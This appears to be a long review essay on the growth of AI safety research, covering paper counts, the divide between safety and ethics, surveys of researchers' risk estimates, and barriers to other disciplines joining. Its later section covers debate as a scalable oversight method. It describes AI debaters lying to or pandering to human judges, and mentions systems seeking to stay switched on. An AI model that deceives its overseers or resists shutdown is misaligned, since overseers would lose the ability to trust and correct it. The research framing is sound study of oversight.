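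Even so, this is good evidence that AI safety has spread well beyond the people who first organised around it. Charitable funding explains little of the growth directly. About one in 20 papers (120) name Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in their acknowledgements, and the next most common charitable funder appears in ten papers. The social research on genetics and nanotechnology depended much more on dedicated grants.

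These outsiders are still mostly machine learning researchers, because papers in ICML have to satisfy machine learning reviewers. The figures therefore show computer scientists recognising AI safety as a subject, but provide almost no evidence about lawyers, sociologists or historians.

Of the 2,328 papers, the largest group, 657, was about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Another 286 were about red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Only 26 papers, or 1.1%, were about policy and governance, and another eight were about strategy and forecasting.

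Only 21 of the 2,182 safety papers at Silva's ten conferences concerned policy and governance. Law professors have little reason to send articles to NeurIPS, but three of the ten conferences were on ethics and society and welcome such work. Silva's ethics class contained another 183 papers on governance and law and 313 on philosophical foundations. Scholars who write about regulation or moral philosophy therefore do take part in these conferences, but most of their work counts as ethics under Silva's definition.

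Social science methods are even rarer in safety papers. Silva found that 94% of these papers relied on automated measurements of models. About 1% included a study with human participants and 0.4% included an audit of a system, compared with about 10% and 4.9% of ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, and that share hardly changed as the field grew. Eight abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities, which was Silva's main concern.

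### Why the broadest count is so much larger

ETO's total of about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 is more than 200 times the 215 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023. Both numbers can be right, because ETO searched all the works with an English title and abstract in a collection of hundreds of millions, and its definition of AI safety included security and related concerns. ETO presents its total as an estimate, partly because its trained classifier made some false matches.

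ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research, lower than the 8.3% at the conferences because ETO's figures cover earlier years. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up 0.9% of the conference total, so ETO's broader definition gave a share about twice as high for nearly the same years. The conference share then rose more than fivefold by 2026, after ETO's figures end. ETO also found that annual output of safety research roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023.

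The average safety article in ETO's data had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but ETO did not report which disciplines the citations came from.

The newest figures in ETO's Research Almanac cover 2019 to 2024. The Almanac lists 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Over the period, annual output grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India.

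Joining the two sets of figures into one series would be a mistake. In the earlier data, the United States had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The later data include fewer American articles despite covering a busier period, so the classifier or the records of authors' employers must have changed. The Almanac lists countries, universities and companies but does not divide safety articles by discipline.

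### Counts from before ChatGPT

Two older studies describe the field before chatbots became popular. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. The number of papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003, but there was hardly any work on AI policy until 2018.

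Juric and colleagues found so few policy papers that they saw no point in ranking the journals. They named *Computer Law and Security Review* as one outlet, so legal scholars had at least begun to publish on the subject. The start date of 2018 may be too late, because lawyers often wrote about "algorithms" or "robots" instead of AI.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) identified eight clusters of AI safety research. These held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. The clusters came from a map of science by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups papers by how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya started with 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers concerned AI and at least 5% contained a safety keyword, then read titles and abstracts to choose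 the eight.

Grouping papers by citations can find relevant ones that use unexpected words, but it also brings in papers on other subjects. Toner and Acharya suspected that many papers in the three clusters on learning human goals were really about making robots more responsive to their users.

Toner and Acharya defined AI safety as technical research and excluded legal, political and social work, so legal articles on controlling AI would not have counted towards their total. A separate cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, which included philosophical work, came closest to a count of humanities research. They judged about 41% of it relevant to safety. The most cited work in the cluster was *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's popular book of technological forecasts. Early social research on nanotechnology had similarly relied on Eric Drexler's visionary writing.

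### The only breakdown by discipline

The best available breakdown by subject comes from Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan's *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (2025). They searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025. Scopus assigns subjects to each journal or conference, and many have more than one, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

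| Subject | Documents | Share of the 608 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 455 | 75% |
| Engineering | 163 | 27% |
| Mathematics | 141 | 23% |
| Arts and humanities | 77 | 13% |
| Social sciences | 77 | 13% |
| Medicine | 40 | 7% |
| Business and management | 24 | 4% |
| Economics | 10 | 2% |

Azmi and colleagues published lower percentages, such as 6.8% for the arts and humanities, because they divided by the number of subject labels instead of the number of documents. Some documents probably carry both the humanities and social science labels, so the two groups together account for between 77 and 154 documents, or 13% to 25% of the total.

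That is a larger proportion than the conference data suggests, but the numbers are tiny for 30 years. Philosophers seem to have written many of the humanities papers. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, published 12 of the 608 documents, making it the fourth most common outlet. Economics had only ten documents. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy alone had 25, as many as the whole University of Oxford.

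Law has no row in the table because Scopus includes it in the social sciences. Azmi and colleagues call law marginal but give no number. There appears to be no count of AI safety articles in law reviews or in history or literature journals. A search for two exact phrases would miss an article on who is liable for an autonomous system, and Scopus covers books and humanities journals poorly. The real contribution of these disciplines could be several times larger than the table suggests.

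Azmi and colleagues also report that fewer than 7% of the co-authored papers had both a computer scientist and an ethicist or legal scholar among their authors. This figure deserves little weight because they describe no method for identifying an author's discipline.

### Measuring the divide between safety and ethics

The largest study of who works with whom compares AI safety and AI ethics, two fields whose supporters disagree about which risks deserve attention. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

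They gave each paper a score equal to the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. They scored each author in the same way by combining that author's papers.

A network of five people shows how the measures work. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study safety and have all written with one another. Dev and Emma study ethics and have written together, and Carla has also written with Dev. That makes five links, four of them between people in the same group.

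Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group, which here is 80%. Three of the four links that involve a safety author stay within safety (75%), and one of the two that involve an ethics author stays within ethics (50%). The overall figure is higher than both because the link between Carla and Dev, which crosses groups, is included in each group's figure but counted only once in the total.

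The other two measures concern chains of co-authors between the groups. Four of the six pairs of a safety author and an ethics author are within two steps of each other, while Ana and Ben are each three steps from Emma. Carla, who has the most co-authors, is on the shortest chain for all six pairs, and if she left, no chain would connect the two groups.

| Measure | Five-author example | Roytburg and Miller |
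|---|---|---|
| Homophily, all links | 80% | 83.1% |
| Homophily, safety | 75% | 73.5% |
| Homophily, ethics | 50% | 68.2% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected | 67% within two steps | 16.9% within five steps |
| Shortest chains through the best-connected authors | 100% through Carla | 88.1% through the top 5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities are deeply separate and connected mainly by a few people. In their summary, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results behind that figure are based on authors rather than papers.

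Safety and ethics researchers do rely on a few prolific authors to connect them, but this has little to do with the boundary between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, 86.4% of the chains still ran through the top 5%. Almost any two groups in this network would therefore depend on the same prolific authors.

The figures for pairs suggest some separation between the two fields, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if authors had been labelled at random. But an earlier version of Roytburg and Miller's paper reports that 23.6% of safety pairs and only 15.0% of ethics pairs were connected within the same distance. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety author than to another ethics author.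 Ethics researchers seem to form many small groups rather than a single closed one.

### Whether the method exaggerates the divide

The main homophily figure depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated people who publish on both subjects. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of these were mixed. Yet the three homophily figures don't include a separate mixed group. Let *x* be the number of links between safety and ethics. A safety homophily of 73.5% implies 2.77*x* links within safety, and an ethics homophily of 68.2% implies 2.14*x* links within ethics. The overall figure is then 4.92*x* divided by 5.92*x*, or 83.1%, which is the published figure.

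Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, though they do not explain how. If they had dropped the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100% by definition. A pure safety author has no ethics keywords in any paper, and a pure ethics author has no safety keywords, so the keywords of any paper they wrote together would make at least one of them mixed.

They describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but about half of the people did not work exclusively on either. How these people are classified can change the percentage a great deal. If Carla had published on both subjects, the figure would be 80% if she were counted as a safety author, 60% as an ethics author, and 40% as a separate group.

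Sorting by keyword can also exaggerate the divide, because a paper that matches only one keyword always counts as pure. If a paper draws equally on both subjects, so that each matching keyword is equally likely to come from either list, it still has a 50% chance of looking pure with two matches and a 25% chance with three. The true number of mixed papers is therefore probably higher than 609.

Another problem is that the same papers determine both how researchers are labelled and who is linked to whom, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if no divide existed. Suppose a coin toss decided the subject of every paper, and take two people who have each written two papers, one of them together. If the shared paper is about safety, each person has a 75% chance of being labelled a safety researcher, with ties settled at random for each person. The chance that their labels match is 0.75²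 + 0.25², or 62.5%. If they wrote both papers together, it rises to 75%.

Shuffling labels among authors ignores this effect and gives a figure of about 50% for two groups of similar size. The published figure of 83.1% is well above that, but a fairer test would shuffle the subjects among the papers and then recalculate each author's label. The published figure might well pass this test too, by a smaller margin.

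Other errors could hide part of a real divide. In a trial on 75 unrelated papers, Roytburg and Miller found that their keywords wrongly flagged 41% as safety and 56% as ethics. The language model later removed most irrelevant papers, but the labels in the network still came from keywords. Random mistakes in these labels would make some colleagues in the same field look like members of different groups. The model also classified each paper as safety or ethics, so repeating the analysis with its labels would be an easy check.

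Leaving out single-paper authors probably lowered the measured homophily. Each of them takes the label of their one paper, so any two people who wrote only that paper will match. Only 9% of the 16,126 excluded authors were mixed, compared with 51% of those who remained. But the exclusion also removes people who crossed over just once, such as a lawyer who helped a team of computer scientists with a single paper.

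Silva's data give evidence, independent of co-authorship, that safety and ethics researchers are divided. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, and fewer than 9% of safety abstracts used ethics vocabulary. But about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences, so the two groups often attend the same meetings.

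*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers were both concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics researchers paid more attention to injustice and existing harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. A lack of shared concerns is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the two groups co-author so few papers.

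### What co-authorship leaves out

Smaller maps are limited instead by which papers they start from. *What holds AI safety together?* traced co-authorship among 1,815 people at 363 institutions, but started from 200 hand-picked papers. A commenter on the post objected that the selection reflected what one community considered essential reading. A map drawn this way can show how established safety researchers are connected, but it will miss newcomers whose papers are not yet considered essential.

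None of these networks shows how often computer scientists work with scholars from other disciplines. Roytburg and Miller labelled people by what they wrote about, so a computer scientist who designs a fairness test and a philosopher of justice both count as ethics authors. Li and colleagues used authors' departments to measure the mix of disciplines in research on large language models. Doing the same for the 2,328 safety papers would show how many had at least one author from a law school or a philosophy or sociology department.

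## Why scholars stay away: surveys and stated objections

Knowing authors' departments would show how few lawyers and sociologists write about AI safety, but not why the others don't. Some may never have come across the subject, some may know the arguments and reject them, and some may accept them but assume that the work belongs to computer scientists. Asking them would be the simplest way to find out, but nobody appears to have published a survey of legal scholars, sociologists or historians on AI safety. The available surveys cover AI researchers, philosophers and people who already study AI's risks.

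### What AI researchers know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct test of familiarity. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated how well they knew various terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

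| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
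| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make as few errors as possible on known examples | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling how neighbouring variables depend on one another | 41% |

At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better. The last two terms in the table come from ordinary machine learning, and about two-fifths of respondents barely knew those either, so specialisation explains some of the ignorance. Familiarity has probably risen since the survey, as safety papers have become more common at machine learning conferences.

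Respondents who knew the safety terms were less sceptical. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The data only weakly support this. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people. Field also recruited safety researchers through a fellowship, and the published averages imply that seven or eight took part. These researchers know the terms and worry about the risks because of their work, and in such a small sample they could produce much of the correlation. Even with them included, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

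Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a mild treatment, but it would probably have had some effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

### Never having thought about it

A much larger survey allows a better comparison between people who have thought about the subject and people who have not. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of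 the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who led the survey, looks separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so they were about as worried as everyone else, which counts against Field's explanation. The comparison is fairly rough, because many people choose round numbers like 5% and a median can stay the same while the answers above and below it change.

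These numbers depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked nearly the same question before it began. Some sceptics also refuse to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who expect disaster, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace thinks such refusals are too few to matter much, and the steady 5% among people with little interest in the subject supports her.

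Scholars who agree that AI risks deserve concern do not necessarily research them. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A law professor could accept the first statement and still conclude that the problem belongs to technical researchers.

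### Philosophers on machine minds

Philosophy is the only humanities discipline with a large survey that touches on AI. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the views of 1,785 philosophers in late 2020, 23% of those invited. None of the 100 questions concerned AI risk, but one asked which groups have some conscious members. About 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems are conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. For future AI systems, the figures were 39% and 27%.

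Only 6% of the philosophers who saw this question skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue. So two years before ChatGPT, most were willing to consider a speculative question about future machines, perhaps because their discipline already studied the puzzle of consciousness. Kuhn's account would predict this. They might not have engaged as readily with a question about losing control of AI.

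The survey also let philosophers answer "insufficiently familiar", which helps separate ignorance from disagreement. On Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice, 40% chose that answer or skipped the question. Other disciplines could offer the same option. A survey of law professors, for example, could include it along with an invented term, to identify respondents who claim to know things they don't.

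### How far off very capable AI seems

In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent estimates, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, but gives no response rate. The panel estimated when most of its own members would agree that an AI system meeting a demanding standard existed. The system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

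The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and a 20% chance by 2039. A scholar who starts her first post at 32 in 2026 will be 56 in 2050, so even these fairly distant dates fall within a normal career.

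The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Present harms and distant risks

Many critics think that work on distant risks takes attention from people whom AI is already harming, since legislators' time and research money are limited. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm needs help now, and there is a record of the harm and a court that can hear the case. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson pointed out in a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

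O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) offer survey evidence for this view in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. They conclude that researchers and policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

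The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the answers were sorted. Alignment and control had a separate category (4.0%), as did superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, because some answers may fall into two categories. Merging other categories would raise their totals too; malicious use and misuse together reach about 20%. The response rate was also low. The published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses analysed represent only 4.3% of the people invited.

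The question's wording matters more. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may still name misinformation as her main worry because it is already happening. This result is therefore compatible with that of Grace and colleagues, and neither shows that researchers dismiss the other kind of risk.

Specialists in AI risk seem to worry about both kinds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Even with sensible precautions, five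 risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

That list mixes concerns usually associated with AI safety and AI ethics. But experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the ratings for different risks may come from different people. When all the experts chose three main concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

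None of this settles whether AI safety research displaces research on present harms. Showing that it does would require finding funders who cut grants for work on present harms when they began to fund safety, or scholars who switched from one to the other. The two often need the same legal tools. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, would help both welfare claimants harmed by AI systems and regulators watching for early signs of more serious harm.

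### The founding community

Another objection is about who chose the field's questions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace AI safety to overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future. Ahmed and colleagues describe how careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the field through an advice site, learn on a forum which arguments count as good, and then may win a prize for answering a funder's question.

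A scholar from outside this circle may find that its members have already decided what the problem is. A sociologist might want to ask whether a few companies should control such powerful systems, but the available grants fund work on making those companies' models behave as intended. Lazar and Nelson argued that a technical agenda could not answer such questions, and that safety research had to study AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

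People inside the field also complain about this. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. One governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there. A social researcher thought the attempts to bridge the two fields had been superficial.

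A question is not bad because of where it came from. The community has also lost much of its influence over who takes part, since most safety papers at the large machine learning conferences now have no known tie to a safety organisation or funder. The range of questions has widened much less, because most of the newcomers are machine learning researchers.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give the more general reply that safety has never been only about existential risk. They argue that presenting it that way drives off people who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public and provokes resistance to useful precautions. Most of the work they reviewed dealt with practical problems in existing systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers with their inputs. They see this work as continuing the safety research that engineers have long done on other technologies.

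They are right that a scholar can contribute without holding any view about extinction. But they searched for words such as "robust" as well as "safe", so some of the breadth they found comes from their search terms. A broad definition also does little to persuade a scholar who thinks that research on losing control of AI is a mistake, because she can call her own work on discrimination "AI safety" and continue to ignore the rest of the field.

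### Claims about events that have never happened

Scholars learn to distrust claims they can't check, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely superintelligent machines are to destroy civilisation. Even experts disagree enormously about the risk. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%.

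*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical essay by a mathematician, collects more recent estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Journals in most disciplines would refuse to publish an estimate that experts could place anywhere between 1% and 99%.

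One reply is that the overall number matters less than the steps behind it. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), a philosophy paper, reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or governments might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones.

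Breaking up the argument helps explain why estimates differ so much, because it shows how moderate disagreements at each step multiply into a huge disagreement at the end. If someone gives each of the four a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With 80% for each, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and with 20% it is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

It also turns a forecast into questions that scholars can study. Political scientists and international lawyers can compare treaties on other dangerous technologies to assess whether governments could agree on a ban and enforce it. They don't need an estimate of the probability of extinction to do this, and their answers would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small.

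Grace replies that people can't avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is already relying on a guess about what AI will do, and she thinks the rough estimates of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unspoken guess. Her argument justifies making estimates but not trusting them, and she accepts that they are unlikely to be very reliable.

The objection is strongest for disciplines that work by observation, because an ethnographer or survey researcher has little to observe in an event that may happen in 2050. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to compare methods that involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, with methods that do not, such as building an automated test. The advantage of involving people was smaller when the risk lay in the future.

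However, some of the missing evidence concerns systems already in use. One policy manager told Bo and colleagues that the studies needed for AI policy were "non-existent yet". Social scientists who wait for better evidence before joining may be waiting for evidence that only they would collect.

### Old problems under new names

A lawyer or philosopher may see familiar problems in AI safety, described in unfamiliar words. Someone who gives instructions to an agent can't foresee every situation, and the agent may have other interests. Lawyers and economists have studied this for generations without calling it alignment. Coherent extrapolated volition closely resembles an old proposal in ethics, that what is good for people is what they would want if fully informed. Saeri and colleagues themselves explain AI companies' incentives with "moral hazard", an established economic term for taking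 risks at others' expense, and compare their experts' views on responsibility with product liability law.

This objection repeats Easterbrook's argument about the law of the horse, and Lessig's reply applies here too. Rules about human agents rely on facts about humans. An employee usually understands what her employer would obviously not want, fears dismissal and has money that a court can take. An AI system may lack that understanding, has no assets of its own, and can run as thousands of copies at once. Studying which parts of agency law still work without those facts would teach lawyers something about agency law in general.

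If the problems really are old, lawyers and philosophers would already have many of the tools needed to work on them, which is also a reason to take part. The objection may better explain why scholars don't call their work AI safety than why they don't do such work, since a lawyer who thinks that alignment is a branch of agency law will write about it as agency law.

### Practical barriers

Scholars who accept the case for AI safety research may still face practical obstacles to doing it. Bo and colleagues asked their 93 respondents to rate how much various obstacles had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Effects on publication (1.0) and careers (0.9) were among the lowest rated.

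One interviewee estimated that a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another lost a major grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI. Social scientists who bring their usual methods to the field therefore compete with colleagues who can publish far more cheaply.

The low rating for careers may understate the problem, because all the respondents already worked on AI safety or ethics and the survey missed anyone whom career worries had kept out. Some interviewees also described serious trouble. A doctoral student with social interests had to make the work look like ordinary AI research to satisfy a supervisor. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

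Developers also replace their models quickly. An industry researcher told Bo and colleagues that it was not always possible to test frequently updated models on human participants. Slow publication makes the problem worse, because readers may be using a different model by the time a social science article appears. Scholars can reduce the problem by studying things that change more slowly, such as how courts assign blame or how organisations respond to warnings.

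Much safety research appears on forums and preprint servers, which most law professors and historians have no professional reason to read. Promotion committees may also give little credit for work published there. Both are plausible obstacles, but nobody seems to have measured how many scholars they deter.

In the table, "measured" means a survey counted or rated the barrier, "reported" means scholars described it in interviews or in print, and "conjectured" means the evidence is indirect. None of the surveys measured how many scholars in other disciplines each barrier keeps away.

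| Barrier | Evidence | Specific to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time, money and participants | Measured, for studies of people | No |
| Lack of collaborators | Measured and reported | No |
| Unfamiliar terms | Measured, among AI researchers | No |
| Harm to careers | Reported; low ratings where measured | No |
| Models that change before publication | Reported | Shared with other research on current AI |
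| Speculative claims | Reported | Partly |
| Work on forums and preprint servers | Conjectured | Partly |
| Old problems under new names | Conjectured | No |
| Distrust of the founding community | Reported | Mostly |
| Preference for work on present harms | Reported | Mostly |

Scholars of any new subject would face most of these barriers, and those who studied the internet and nanotechnology faced several of them. The speculation problem is worse for AI safety than it was for nanotechnology, because AI safety's central concern is an event that researchers hope never to observe.

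The most unusual barrier is the existence of a related field, AI ethics. A lawyer or sociologist who worries about AI can join a field with its own conferences, many colleagues who share her methods, and harms she can document now. In Silva's data, most papers on governance belonged to AI ethics. Early internet researchers had no comparable field to join. Some scholars who seem to be staying away from AI safety are probably already studying AI's dangers in AI ethics.

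## Recruiting the humanities, law and social sciences into alignment work

AI safety researchers were asking social scientists for help well before chatbots became popular. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), both then at OpenAI, noted that developers can teach an AI system what people want by asking people to judge its answers. If the judges are biased or the questions are too hard for them, the system will learn the wrong things even if the engineering is excellent. Finding out how well people judge requires experiments on people, and most machine learning researchers have little experience of running them.

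### Two debaters and a judge

Irving and Askell built their case around a training method called debate, which Irving and others had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A human judge reads the transcript and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so developers can train the systems by having them play against each other, as they do with Go-playing systems.

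Irving and Askell hope that honesty will be the best way to win a debate, because an opponent can expose a lie. In one of their examples, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The traveller has heard only one of many possible objections to Bali, but a skilled debater would have picked the one most likely to succeed, so its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too.

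Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Debate should help judges reach fairer verdicts if they give up a prejudice once someone points it out, but judges who like having their prejudices confirmed will reward the system that panders to them. They suspected that debate would work only for judges above some level of ability, but they did not know whether most people were above it.

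No AI system in 2019 could sustain a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people should play both debaters and the judge. Psychologists could then run the experiments without knowing any machine learning.

Such experiments are hard to design. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge, who still needs some facts they can check. The full argument also has to be too long to write out, or the honest debater could just present a proof.

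Irving and Askell had informally tried two versions of debate. In one, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In the other version, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, judges could ask questions, and every judge identified the honest expert.

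One of their worries was that people may be bad at lying. An honest debater could then win an experiment for a reason that would not apply to an AI system, and researchers would approve a method that later failed. They wanted social scientists to guard against such mistakes, and to find out whether training improves judges, whether good judgement carries over from one subject to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals.

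### What happened when people judged debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) came closest to the original plan. Its debaters were hired humans, including members of New York University's debate team, and they had information that the judge lacked. Judges were more accurate and needed less information when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. A comparison with AI debaters suggested that greater skill makes debate more accurate but a single adviser more misleading. That is encouraging for debate, since AI systems are likely to become more persuasive.

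Two later studies used AI debaters, which had become good enough to replace the human ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, as topics and gave each participant only one debate.

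| Study | What judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Rahman and colleagues say in their summary that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures are the differences in accuracy between debate and the single adviser at the end of the sessions. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference was larger for people with mainstream views because the single adviser misled them, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

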